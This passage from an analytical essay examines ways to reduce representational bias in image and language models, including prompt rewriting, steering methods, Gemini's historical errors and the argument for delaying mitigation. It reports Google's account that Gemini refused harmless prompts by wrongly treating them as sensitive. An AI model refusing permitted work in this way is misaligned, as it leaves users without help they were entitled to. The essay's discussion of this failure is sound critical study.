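Jung and colleagues used fine-tuning, in which further training reduces a penalty for departing from proportional representation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAIRFLOW* that each new target requires another round of training, which can also damage abilities the developer wanted to keep. A company that wanted equal shares of each group in stock illustrations, but shares that match the workforce in an encyclopedia, would have to maintain two versions of its model.

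Rewriting the prompt avoids this. A language model expands the user's short request into a detailed description, and the image generator draws that description. In March and April 2024, Baum and Villasenor tested how DALL-E 3 rewrote prompts for *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024). When they asked for "a group of rich people", one rewritten prompt began "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people". Slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some range of skin tones. When they asked for just "rich people", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity, and the pictures generally lacked it.

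The prompt "a successful person" produced 20 young white men in 20 attempts. None of the 20 rewritten prompts specified age, sex or ethnicity, so those details came from the image generator. The sample is small, but a generator that drew young white men 80% of the time would produce 20 in a row only about once in 90 sets of 20. The rewriter could have prevented this, since adding "diverse and representative" by hand made the pictures more varied. It seems to have responded to the words "a group of", which this prompt lacked, although specifying diversity was at least as necessary here.

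### Steering the picture as it forms

*Fair Diffusion* was an early attempt to intervene inside the generator. At each step of generation, a diffusion model predicts which part of the current picture is noise. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, add a push to that prediction. In simplified form,

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(z)+g\,[\epsilon(z,p)-\epsilon(z)]+d\,s\,[\epsilon(z,f)-\epsilon(z,m)].$$

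Here $z$ is the unfinished picture, $\epsilon(z)$ is the noise the model predicts without a prompt, and $\epsilon(z,p)$ is the noise it predicts with the prompt $p$. The middle term is standard and makes the picture follow the prompt, with $g$ setting how closely. The mitigation adds the last term, which compares the predictions for "female person" ($f$) and "male person" ($m$), with $s$ setting its strength. For each picture, the software randomly sets $d$ to 1 or −1 with equal probability, which pushes the picture towards one sex and away from the other.

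Friedrich and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations, of which 86 leaned male and 64 leaned female. Afterwards, the median share of women in each set was within four percentage points of 50%. Some occupations still missed the target, and "dishwasher" was one of the worst, probably because the word also means a kitchen appliance. Instructions to show non-binary people gave unreliable results.

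A weighted coin would produce 70% women, or any other share. The same control would let someone make a stereotype worse, as Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge. Separate tosses guarantee variety only over many pictures. Even with a fair coin, a user who asks for four pictures gets four people of the same sex one time in eight.

FairFlow applies a similar idea to a newer design in which text and picture pass together through a long stack of layers. Chen and colleagues built it for two such models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, as follows:

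1. They write pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "male nurse" and "female nurse", and generate both pictures from the same starting noise.
2. They generate the first picture again, but early in the process they replace one layer's output with the output of the same layer from the second run. If the result looks much more like the second picture, that layer helps to determine the attribute. They selected four layers in FLUX.1-dev and six in Stable Diffusion 3.
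3. For each selected layer, they train a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that moves the layer's output from the first version towards the second. A penalty on large vectors discourages irrelevant changes, for instance to the lighting.
4. When a user requests a picture, the software adds the vectors to the selected layers during the early part of generation, when the main features of the person are taking shape.

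If $h$ is a layer's output, $c$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the chosen strength, the new output is

$$\tilde h=\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h+\alpha c\rVert}\,(h+\alpha c).$$

The fraction restores the output to its original length, which helps preserve the quality of the picture. Each group's share depends on how often the software applies each vector.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 100 occupations that they had not used to build it, with six pictures of each. They scored fairness from 0, when every picture shows the same group, to 1, when $k$ groups have equal shares $p_i$:

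$$F=1-\frac{\sum_i |p_i-1/k|}{2(1-1/k)}.$$

A 70% to 30% split between two sexes scores 0.6. The table compares FairFlow with three other methods, including BiasNeuron, which finds and alters the parts of a model most responsible for a bias. Fairness is the average over tests of gender, race and the two combined. The last three columns are for Stable Diffusion 3.

| Method | Fairness, FLUX.1-dev | Fairness, Stable Diffusion 3 | Match with prompt | Picture quality | Extra time |
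|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128 | 0.148 | 0.707 | 0.749 | – |
| BiasNeuron | 0.248 | 0.137 | 0.710 | 0.738 | – |
| FairImagen | 0.223 | 0.188 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 3.24 s |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.344 | 0.523 | 0.574 | 0.488 | 6.00 s |
| FairFlow | 0.548 | 0.582 | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.06 s |

FairFlow achieves large gains with small side effects. On Stable Diffusion 3, how well images matched the prompt fell by 2% and picture quality fell by 5%, although quality fell by 11% when FairFlow balanced gender and race together.

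FairFlow's scores may also be better than they look. If Chen and colleagues scored each occupation separately and then averaged, a generator that chose gender at random with equal odds for each picture would score only about 0.69 for gender, because six random choices often split unevenly. FairFlow scored about 0.60 on both models.

The comparison with *Fair Diffusion* is less reliable. Chen and colleagues treat it as a method that adds instructions to the prompt, but the original changes the model's noise predictions and was built for an older model design. Even so, it scored better than FairFlow on gender in Stable Diffusion 3 (0.648 against FairFlow's 0.597), but greatly reduced image quality.

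Searching for the right layers also seems to matter less than the paper suggests. In Stable Diffusion 3, steering randomly chosen layers improved fairness about two-thirds as much as steering the selected ones, and produced slightly better pictures.

All these scores treat equal shares as the ideal. *FairGen* (2025) presents another steering method, which explicitly lets the user decide which distribution is fair and then aims for it. This separates two ways a mitigation can fail. Better steering can help if the mitigation misses a sensible target (an engineering failure), but not if it hits its target and still does harm because the target was wrong or left something out (a conceptual failure).

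### DALL-E 2's reported success

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI wanted the people in the pictures to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

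The twelvefold figure comes from an internal evaluation. OpenAI did not give the number of users or the two percentages behind the ratio. If the ratio compares percentages, at most one user in twelve, or about 8%, saw diverse backgrounds in the pictures before the change. The percentage afterwards is much less certain, since a rise from 1% to 12% would fit the claim as well as a rise from 8% to 96%.

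The change still reasonably counts as a success at making the pictures visibly more varied. Early users had complained about biased pictures, and within months OpenAI responded with a change that users noticed. But the evaluation does not show that OpenAI reached its stated target. A set of firefighters could look diverse to an American user and still include far too few Asian people to match the world's population. OpenAI also did not report whether the newly visible groups appeared in respectful roles.

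### Gemini's false history

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images of people. Within three weeks, users had shown that it drew German soldiers of the Second World War as a racially diverse group. Baum and Villasenor report that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said, "We definitely messed up on the image generation." Meta's image generator attracted similar criticism for its images of the American Founding Fathers.

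Google paused the feature. On 23 February, one of its senior vice-presidents gave two causes for the failures in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", so it produced false pictures. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

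Raghavan also said that someone who asks for football players may well want people of several ethnicities, while someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in a particular historical setting should get exactly that. This policy is sensible, and many critics of the pictures would probably accept it. On Google's account, then, the failure was mostly in the engineering, because the system could not distinguish requests that left the person's ethnicity open from those that did not. But Raghavan did not say whether the tuning had changed the model itself or the prompts it received, so outsiders cannot tell which of the two failed.

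The feature returned about six months later, on 28 August 2024 (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). It used a new model, Imagen 3, and at first only paying subscribers could use it, in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red teaming and "clear product principles". Google gave no figures for historical accuracy before or after, so its announcement is evidence that it worked on the problem, but not of how much of the problem it solved.

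### Prompt rewriting in current products

Developers still rewrite prompts. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers, says that a language model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises each prompt "for improved performance" and returns the revised text with the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that uses reasoning and web searches to develop a basic request into a researched picture. The successor to Images 2.0, Images 2.6, has its own card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

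Google's prompt rewriter for Imagen 3 and 4 was on by default. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* says the tool adds detail to prompts to produce better pictures. Google appears to have closed Imagen to programmers on 30 June 2026 and directed them to Gemini's image generation, according to cljdoc, which hosts documentation for software libraries.

OpenAI and Google both say they rewrite prompts to produce better pictures, but the added detail can also affect who appears in them. In the DALL-E 3 tests, one rewritten prompt for "a successful person" added a tailored suit, a luxury watch and a high-rise office. An auditor who can read the revised prompt can check whether such details came from the rewriter or from the image model. According to OpenAI's guide, programmers can read the revised prompt, while Google's rewriter returned its text only when the original prompt was shorter than 30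 words.

### The cost in historical accuracy

The Gemini pictures were anecdotes that users chose because they were absurd. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues measured how often the same thing happens in general. They assembled 756 cases, each with a historical event, a type of participant and a record of which races or sexes took part. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled them with the help of Wikipedia. Two volunteers checked 130 cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

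The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw the participants, with and without an instruction to make them diverse. They could not include Gemini because Google had paused it. A classifier sorted the faces into groups, and the researchers calculated how often a group's presence or absence in the picture matched the record. They report that diversity instructions reduced this accuracy by 11.03% on average. For race in DALL-E 3, it fell from 64.9% to about 56.5%.

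Accuracy was therefore poor even without the instructions. Some of the errors probably came from the classifier, since one misclassified face is enough to add a race to the labels for a picture. If a classifier gets 5% of faces wrong, it will misclassify at least one in a crowd of 20 about 64% of the time. But the same classifier also labelled the pictures from plain prompts, so its mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy.

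The instructions increased racial diversity in 54.7% of the cases, and the pictures became less accurate in 63.8% of those. In the rest, the added diversity was harmless or corrected a picture that had left someone out.

Wan and colleagues then tried to keep the diversity instruction without the false history. Telling a language model to think step by step before writing the prompt was not enough, because the model could correctly work out that only men had taken part in an event and still plan how to add women. They got better results by having the language model read relevant Wikipedia passages and put the facts into the prompt. DALL-E 3's accuracy on race then rose to about 69%, higher than with no diversity instruction at all.

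This is encouraging because it suggests that a system can show a range of people when the facts allow it and follow the historical record when they don't. But the figure probably somewhat overstates how well the method works. The method searched Wikipedia the same way the researchers did when labelling the cases, so it would tend to repeat any mistakes in their labels. It also depends on a written record, and Wikipedia covers some peoples' history much better than others'.

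### More women, described in the same ways

Historical accuracy is about who appears, and a mitigation can get that right and still leave people stereotyped. *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) found this in biographies and personas (short profiles of imaginary people) that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 wrote for 63 occupations, using prompts that did not mention gender.

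On average, the texts described more women than men. Earlier research had found that language models linked male-dominated jobs with men, but these models often described mostly women even in those jobs. Plumbers, carpenters and some other manual workers were exceptions. The models also exaggerated the share of women in jobs that women already dominate. Non-binary people never appeared in the texts from GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1.

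To find out how the models portrayed these people, the researchers developed a method called GAS(P), which has four steps:

1. Generate texts about each occupation, some from prompts that specify a gender and some from prompts that do not.
2. Associate each text from the open prompts with a gender by counting words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs".
3. Statistically test which words distinguish the women from the men within each occupation, and whether the differences resemble those in the texts that had a gender specified.
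4. Probe the differences by comparing them with research on stereotypes.

The third step has to compare lists of words. Let $S$ be the words that distinguish women in the open texts, and let $A$ and $B$ be the words that distinguish women and men in the texts with a specified gender. A language tool represents each word as a point, so that words with similar meanings lie close together. For each word in $S$, the researchers find the distance to the nearest word in $A$, and the average of these distances is $CH(S,A)$. The score is

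$$\Delta(S\,\|\,A,B)=CH(S,A)-CH(S,B).$$

If the average distance is 0.3 to the list for specified women and 0.5 to the list for specified men, the score is −0.2. A negative score means that the model describes these women much as it does when explicitly asked for a woman. The same calculation for men usually gives a positive score. Equal scores would mean that the distinguishing words carry no sign of gender on this measure.

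Mickel and colleagues found significant differences between how all three models described women and men, and the gap widened on average from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini. Words about caring, empathy and appearance were mostly associated with women. Sports words split completely by gender, with some associated only with women and the others only with men. Family words were now associated more with men, which reverses a familiar stereotype. The researchers suggest that a deliberate intervention may explain this reversal.

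Increasing a group's share can make a stereotype appear more often. Suppose 30% of a model's biographies of women engineers dwell on how nurturing they are. If women rise from 20% to 70% of the engineers, the share of all engineer biographies that dwell on a woman being nurturing rises from 6% to 21%, even though the model describes women the same way as before. This calculation leaves out the benefit of showing readers far more women engineers.

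The study is limited as evidence about mitigation because Mickel and colleagues inferred from the results that developers had intervened, but could not compare a model before and after a known change. A statistically significant difference in wording can also be small or harmless. Mickel and colleagues treat words such as "resilience" as a problem because praising people for enduring hardship can distract from its causes, and some readers will find that too suspicious. The differences in wording about caring and appearance are harder to dismiss, since they match stereotypes that women have long complained about.

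This failure is mainly conceptual. If developers did set out to put more women in the biographies, they succeeded, but counting women doesn't measure how the biographies describe them. Neutral wording may have had a comparable side effect in the animal stories, where "she" seems to have been replaced by "it" more often than "he" was.

### Passing the test and keeping the association

Fine-tuning can also teach a language model to reject stereotypes when asked about them directly, without removing the associations from its other responses. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in eight models whose developers had tuned them to follow human values, using an adapted version of the implicit association test. Because a chatbot's speed means little, the researchers didn't time the models but asked each one to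 pair words with groups, such as matching words about science and the arts with a man's name or a woman's.

The models' word pairings followed common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, although the same models looked unbiased on standard tests. Pairing words is an artificial task, and a model might follow a stereotype simply because it has learned what people usually associate. Bai and colleagues therefore also asked the models to choose between two people instead of assessing each one separately, and found biases there too. This makes the finding more relevant to practice, since an employer might ask a chatbot which of two colleagues should lead a project.

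Tuning may still have been useful despite these results, because a model will insult fewer people once its answers no longer endorse the claim that women are bad at maths.

### When equal treatment is the mistake

Many mitigations rest on the assumption that a fair model treats all groups identically. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) challenges that assumption with examples in which identical treatment is a mistake. The American military draft applies to men and not to women, so a chatbot that gives both the same answer about it is wrong. Calling Muslims terrorists is probably more harmful than calling girls terrorists, because only the first remark draws on an existing prejudice, so a content filter that weighs the two equally probably misjudges the harm.

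The researchers wrote 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios and put them to ten models. Only some questions call for distinguishing between groups, so a model cannot do well by always or never doing so. The questions also separate matters of fact, such as the military draft, from matters of value, such as the relative harm of two insults. Anyone can look up the answers to the factual questions, but the answers to the others depend on moral judgements, and someone who disagrees with the researchers' judgements could reasonably dispute a model's score.

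Wang, Phan and colleagues found that models that did well on existing fairness tests did not necessarily do well on theirs, and that common ways of reducing bias could make models worse at recognising differences that matter. One possible reason is that a model that always answers "there is no difference" would get a perfect score on any test that penalises distinctions. A developer who trained a model towards that score would be teaching it to say, wrongly, that young women have to register for the draft.

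## The argument that mitigation should wait, premise by premise

Mitigations have gone wrong often enough to make waiting look attractive. Google's attempt to show a range of people produced false history, and biographies that featured more women still described them in stereotyped ways. Perhaps developers should understand a harm before they try to reduce it. People who think so disagree about how much understanding is enough, and the argument for waiting comes in three versions:

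- Under the strict version, developers change nothing until researchers understand the harm.
- Under the specify-first version, developers may act, but before each fix they have to define the harm and find a valid way to measure it.
- Under the proportionate version, the scale of a fix depends on the strength of the evidence. A small change that is easy to reverse needs little evidence, while a change to how a model depicts everyone needs a lot.

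### Who holds which version

Most researchers who link good mitigation to understanding hold something like the specify-first version of the argument. Corvi and colleagues blame vague definitions for "invalid measurement instruments, and ineffective mitigations", and conclude that measuring and mitigating these harms requires detailed, coherent taxonomies. They offer their own taxonomy as a tool for designing better fixes and do not ask developers to stop in the meantime, although their conclusion, taken literally, would rule out any fix made without one. Wang, Bai and colleagues, who ran the experiments on photo-search errors, similarly call research on people's experiences critical to mitigation.

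In their 2020 review of research on bias in language software, Blodgett and colleagues made the fullest case for understanding harms before mitigating them. Of the 146 papers they read, 23 gave a vague motive or none. About a third showed no apparent moral concern and often treated bias as a problem of system performance. The meaning of "bias" varied even among papers on the same task, such as machine translation.

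Blodgett and colleagues therefore recommended that researchers draw on fields such as sociolinguistics, which study how language sustains social hierarchies. They also recommended that researchers state which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why, and learn from the communities that a system affects. Without this work, they warned, researchers risk "measuring or mitigating only what is convenient to measure or mitigate".

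None of this is a call to halt fixes. It goes further than the strict version in one respect, because Blodgett and colleagues agree with the complaint that technical fixes take a system's existence for granted. A developer who accepted that complaint might withdraw the system, but would not leave it running unchanged.

Nobody in the research literature seems to defend the strict version of the argument, though someone may have done so elsewhere. A company can still follow it without defending it, by calling for more research whenever somebody complains. Wood and Edenberg (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, argue that confusion over the word "bias" impedes efforts against clear cases of discrimination. They add that attempts to clear up the confusion, though helpful, could also let the people who build these systems deflect accountability. Several practitioners whom Harvey and colleagues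 interviewed gave low priority to measuring harms they could not fix. A company that did the same, and also refused to fix harms it could not measure, would never start work on harms it could neither measure nor fix.

Few people state the proportionate version as a general rule, but several apply it. *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (2024) describes prompting a model to reconsider its answers and remove stereotypes, but warns against relying on this method alone, especially before anyone has examined how it behaves in real use. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) suggests that instructions about what to avoid may work well when the range of possible outputs is narrow but may be insufficient in open-ended tasks, partly because language models have difficulty following longer prompts.

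### The strict argument

The strict version deserves a full statement because its premises are more plausible than its conclusion.

1. A mitigation works reliably only if it targets a specified harm.
2. Researchers have not yet specified or validly measured most representational harms.
3. A fix aimed at a poor proxy for a harm tends to leave the harm in place, hide it or create another.
4. Such a fix costs more than leaving the outputs alone in the meantime.

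Therefore, mitigation should wait.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in, such as the number of women in a set of pictures. The first three premises are about what happens reliably, mostly or usually, so even if all four premises are true, they support a rule with exceptions.

### Fixes without a theory

One argument for the first premise is that knowing more about a harm can change the remedy. Blodgett and colleagues discuss toxicity-rating software that scores tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than tweets without them. An engineer who saw only an accuracy gap might collect more of these tweets and have them labelled the same way. But annotators who don't know the grammatical rules of African-American English may mistake the dialect for rudeness, in which case more labels would repeat the mistake. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that annotators were significantly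 less likely to label such tweets offensive when first told about dialect differences.

The same is true of stereotypes in pictures. Wang, Bai and colleagues asked Americans why particular stereotypes about objects were harmful. Of the reasons people gave, 40% concerned what a stereotype discourages and 26% concerned what it pressures people to do. The researchers suggest that pictures of people departing from the norm could help with restrictive stereotypes. Other stereotypes reflect what people see around them, as when participants said that women often carry handbags. The researchers think that addressing these requires changes in society as well as in the software.

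The standard counterexample is Google Photos. In 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that the new app had filed a photograph of himself and a friend, both Black, under "gorillas". Google had apologised and removed the label by 2 July, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015).

Google could do this without a theory of what makes something demeaning or an estimate of how often the software demeaned people, but it did need to know some history. Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief social architect, said at the time that the software had also labelled people of all races as dogs. An engineer counting errors would treat the dog and gorilla labels alike, since both mistake a person for an animal. Katzman and colleagues explain that the gorilla label is demeaning because of a long history of dehumanising Black people with that comparison. That history was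 common knowledge, so nobody had to wait for research to establish it.

Google's crude fix was to block the terms "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that searches for them in a collection of 40,000 pictures returned no results, and Google confirmed that it had blocked all four. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked then, but they failed in a smaller test for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023).

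Blocking a word also did not fix the cause. Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the software on too few photographs of Black people. When WIRED searched more than 10,000 pictures from face-recognition research for "African american", the only result was a grazing antelope. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a 2020 case in which Google's image-labelling software labelled a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer a "gun".

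Removing the label stopped the insult, which was worth doing even though the underlying weakness came out elsewhere. A defender of waiting could say this proves the premise, because Google had suppressed only a symptom. But Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported the removal "at least for a while", because people rarely need to label gorillas. Better training alone might not have been enough, because Photos had 500 million users in 2018 and an error affecting one user in ten million would still have reached 50 people.

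The fix also did little harm because the missing word did not describe any group of people. A developer who removed the tag "menorah" for fear of applying it wrongly would do more harm. Katzman and colleagues argue that software with tags for Christian objects but none for menorahs erases Judaism.

An image generator has no such shortcut, because deleting a label would not make it draw women as GPs. The first premise is therefore false when a developer only needs to stop an insult that everyone recognises, but much more plausible when the harm is a pattern across thousands of outputs and the developer has to decide what should replace it.

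### What trying a fix can teach

The flaws in StereoSet and similar tests are good evidence for the second premise, that researchers have not specified or validly measured most of these harms. Wang, Phan and colleagues found more evidence when they reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models. Of these, 32 were based on the idea that a fair model treats all groups alike. More than half did not specify whether outputs should match the world as it is or as it should be. For example, a test might compare the jobs a model gives to "the woman" and "the man" without specifying which jobs a fair model would give each of them. Only three benchmarks both fully specified their aim and required models to recognise a difference between groups.

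Some harms are documented well enough to justify action. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026), a review of research and media coverage, found that representational harm was the problem researchers identified most often, usually as stereotyping. This shows that researchers widely agree on what the problem is, but it doesn't establish that each study measured it validly. Extreme results, such as those from generators that depicted people who nearly all looked white, are more convincing because measurement error cannot plausibly explain them.

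People often learn about a harm by trying to fix it, but the strict version also assumes that understanding comes first. In late 2024, Wang, Phan and colleagues tested four published debiasing prompts, including one from *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, on three large models. These prompts tell a model to avoid bias, for instance by ignoring characteristics such as race and sex.

The researchers used two scores. Each benchmark had 1,000 questions where a model should distinguish between groups and 1,000 where it should treat them alike. Let $A$ be the number of correct answers to the first 1,000, and let $W$ be the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group in the other 1,000. Then

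$$\text{difference awareness}=\frac{A}{1000},\qquad \text{contextual awareness}=\frac{A}{A+W}.$$

A model that singled out a group in every question, and chose the right group whenever one should be singled out, would score 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

In nearly every case, the debiasing prompts lowered difference awareness. For instance, a model would correctly answer that women were over-represented in an occupation, but after being told to be fair, it would answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. Wang, Phan and colleagues concluded that no single prompt is likely to teach a model when differences matter.

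A later attempt to fix the problem changed the explanation for it. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. They therefore split the task into two steps, having the model decide whether group differences matter in the situation before it answers the question.

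They tested this on ten models with four sets of questions. In 38 of the 40 combinations, the two steps produced higher difference awareness than asking the question directly, asking the model to check its answer for bias, or giving it definitions of the principles. In 28 of them, the method also beat showing the model a pair of solved examples from the same set.

Zhang and colleagues then used their fix as an experiment. They kept each question the same but told the model either that differences mattered or that they did not, and recorded which units in its network responded. Disabling the units associated with equal treatment lowered scores on questions that called for it by 35% on average, and disabling those associated with difference lowered difference awareness by 17%. Disabling randomly chosen units did much less damage. This fits the idea that the models contain both principles and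 default to the simpler one.

The mitigation does not yet solve the problem. A model can show higher difference awareness because it singles out groups too often, and correcting its answer in the first step sometimes failed to improve its final decisions or made them worse. Some questions also depend on contested values. One asks whether there should be an effort to increase the share of Black Americans among college teachers, and a reader who opposes such efforts would dispute the answer key.

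A defender of waiting can reply that these were laboratory tests, and that the strict version forbids only changes to products people use. That distinction is fair, but a defender who draws it accepts that researchers should go on developing and testing fixes. Laboratory tests also miss some harms. A user, not a researcher, discovered the Google Photos label, and only a change to the real app could protect other users from it.

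### Fixes that backfire

The debiasing prompts also support the third premise, about fixes aimed at poor proxies. Their proxy for fairness was the absence of any difference between groups, and models came closer to meeting it by denying facts.

Katzman and colleagues describe how reducing one representational harm can cause another. Removing all tags that name social groups stops software from treating the boundaries of those groups as fixed, but it can also erase the groups. Making software apply the same mix of tags to Black and white football players may remove a stereotype, but it can also hide how race has affected the players' lives. When the social network Tumblr banned "adult content", it also removed posts from queer communities. Wang, Barocas and colleagues warn of a similar problem in photo captions, where deleting every word on a list can erase the people those words describe.

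Poor testing explains some failures better than ignorance of the harm does. Former employees told The New York Times that Google missed the gorilla problem because it had not asked enough staff to try Photos before the launch. Years later, according to a person who worked there, internal tests showed that Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and the company rushed to fix the problem before release. Testing a few dozen prompts about historical subjects would probably have exposed Gemini's mistakes too.

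The comparison between Photos and Nest is imperfect because Google had learned from the earlier scandal what to look for. Testers can only check for problems that someone has thought of. A tester who only counted the women in generated biographies would have missed the stereotyped descriptions that Mickel and colleagues found, however many biographies the test covered. Some failures therefore come from a poor understanding of the harm.

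Some mitigation mistakes would happen even if developers understood representational harm perfectly. In 2019, for example, Google tried to improve a face-recognition feature on Android phones by adding more people with dark skin to its data. This addressed a likely cause of the feature's errors, but the contractors who collected the face scans reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Google executives called the incident "very disturbing". Closer supervision of the contractors might have prevented it.

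The third premise is therefore a good reason to test fixes for side effects. Wang, Barocas and colleagues caution against designing a fix around one measure of a harm without also checking the fix with other measures. Developers can already do this, and they can also consider who will use the system, as Katzman and colleagues recommend. A social media company might remove a risky tag, while a company that describes pictures for blind people might keep it, because its users may lose more from a missing description than from an occasional wrong one.

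### No untouched model

The case for the fourth premise starts with the harm a bad fix can do beyond its immediate errors. It can make a problem look solved, which reduces the pressure to solve it. Users who have seen one absurd result may also distrust the next change. Wang, Bai and colleagues found no measurable change in people's beliefs after a few stereotypical errors. They warned against concluding from this that waiting does little harm, and their result cannot show that years of delay would be harmless.

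The more basic problem with the fourth premise is that it assumes a company can leave a model's outputs alone. A company that releases a model has already selected and filtered its training data and tuned its answers, and it may also rewrite users' prompts. OpenAI's filter for violent and sexual pictures made women scarcer in DALL-E 2's training data, although the company did not intend to change how the model depicted women. Wang, Phan and colleagues found that the more capable models they tested were better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but no better at recognising differences between groups. They suspect that this second ability depends more on how developers tune a model.

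If developers should not adjust depictions they do not understand, they should not have made these earlier choices either. To be consistent, a supporter of the strict argument would have to ask companies to undo those choices or keep the model off the market. Someone could defend the second option, since Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to consider when not to build systems at all, but it would not justify releasing the model and then refusing to correct it.

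A defender of waiting could answer that existing flaws are at least familiar, while a fix may introduce unexpected ones. This is true, and it is a reason to release changes gradually and keep the old version available, but it does not show that familiar flaws do less harm.

Delay also harms some people more than others. A developer that waits saves money and avoids the embarrassment of a failed fix, while the people depicted continue to see the outputs. In the photo-search studies, women found stereotypical errors more upsetting than men did. People may also disagree about who needs help. When participants named the sex that a stereotype harmed, women named women 79% of the time and men named women 67% of the time, though the difference could be due to chance.

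A crude fix can also fail the people it is meant to protect if nobody follows it up. After learning in 2023 that Google still had not fully solved the problem, Alciné said, "I'm going to forever have no faith in this A.I."

### Questions that research cannot settle

Waiting for research makes sense only if research can eventually provide the answer. It may never do so if Engelmann and Susser are right that the central question is political and needs public debate.

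They describe two kinds of recognition that a group may seek. Recognition as respect means having equal standing whatever one's differences, while recognition as esteem means having those differences valued by others. Suppose some members of a religious minority want generated wedding pictures to show them like any other couple, and others want the pictures to show their traditional clothes and rituals. A survey could measure how many people hold each view but could not establish whose wishes should prevail. If a harm counts as understood only when everyone agrees on what justice requires, the strict version would postpone mitigation forever.

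Research can still answer many of the factual questions in these disputes, such as whether a filter removes posts from queer communities or whether girls who see only male surgeons lose interest in surgery. People who do nothing because the subject is poorly understood have a convenient excuse, and calling the whole subject political would give them a similar one for ignoring evidence.

Public debate may also leave out some of the people depicted, so developers who wait for it to produce an answer may get one that those people had little part in. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* examined 28 media sources and found none that focused on Black-led innovation or community-driven design as a response to representational harm.

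Some mitigations avoid the dispute by giving the choice to the user. Wang, Phan and colleagues give the example of the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Google's translation software began to offer both versions instead of choosing one, so nobody had to decide what share of doctors should be women. This works well when there are two possible answers, but a picture of a crowd involves too many choices to put to the user one by one.

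### The version that survives

The strict version fails mainly because of its fourth premise. Developers cannot leave a model untouched, and the evidence that some fixes backfire does not show that fixes generally do more damage than delay. The strict version also has no criterion for when researchers understand a harm well enough for mitigation to begin.

Defining a harm before trying to reduce it is good advice but too strict as a requirement. If developers had first defined the harm that debiasing prompts were meant to reduce, they might have noticed that "no difference between groups" was a poor definition of fairness. But if Google had always followed this rule, it would have left the gorilla label in Google Photos until someone had validated a measure of how demeaning labels are.

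The proportionate version works in both cases. Google could remove one label on very little evidence because the insult was obvious, the loss was small and the company could restore the label at any time. A change to how a model describes all women, or to when it distinguishes between groups, affects far more outputs, and users may not notice the mistakes it causes. Before making such a change, a developer should say which harm it is meant to reduce and test whether it causes others. Truong and colleagues would also ask the developer to explain why the harm is serious enough to require intervention, since some differences between groups are trivial.

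The proportionate version also needs a rule for reviewing quick fixes, because the urgency that justifies them passes. Google promised longer-term fixes in 2015, but its block on labelling monkeys and apes in photographs was still in place in 2023. Google told The New York Times that year that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm", which may well be right, since few people search their photographs for gorillas. But while the block remained, users could not judge whether the software could now tell a Black person from an ape.

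## Deciding when to act under uncertainty

A developer who accepts the proportionate version still has to judge how much evidence a particular fix needs. That depends on how much damage the fix could do, how soon anyone would notice the damage, and how much harm a delay would cause.

### A fix that will probably help

Suppose a developer has prepared a change to an image generator and is planning for the next ten periods, which could be months. There is a 60% chance that the change helps, which would be worth +10 in every period of use, and a 40% chance that it does damage, at −20 a period. Leaving the generator as it is counts as 0. On average, using the change for one period is worth

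$$0.6\times 10-0.4\times 20=-2.$$

Adopting it irrevocably for all ten periods is therefore worth −20 in expectation, even though it will probably help.

If three periods of research would show whether the change helps, the developer could wait and then use it for the remaining seven periods only if it does. The expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 7 × 10 = 42, so waiting is much better than committing irrevocably now.

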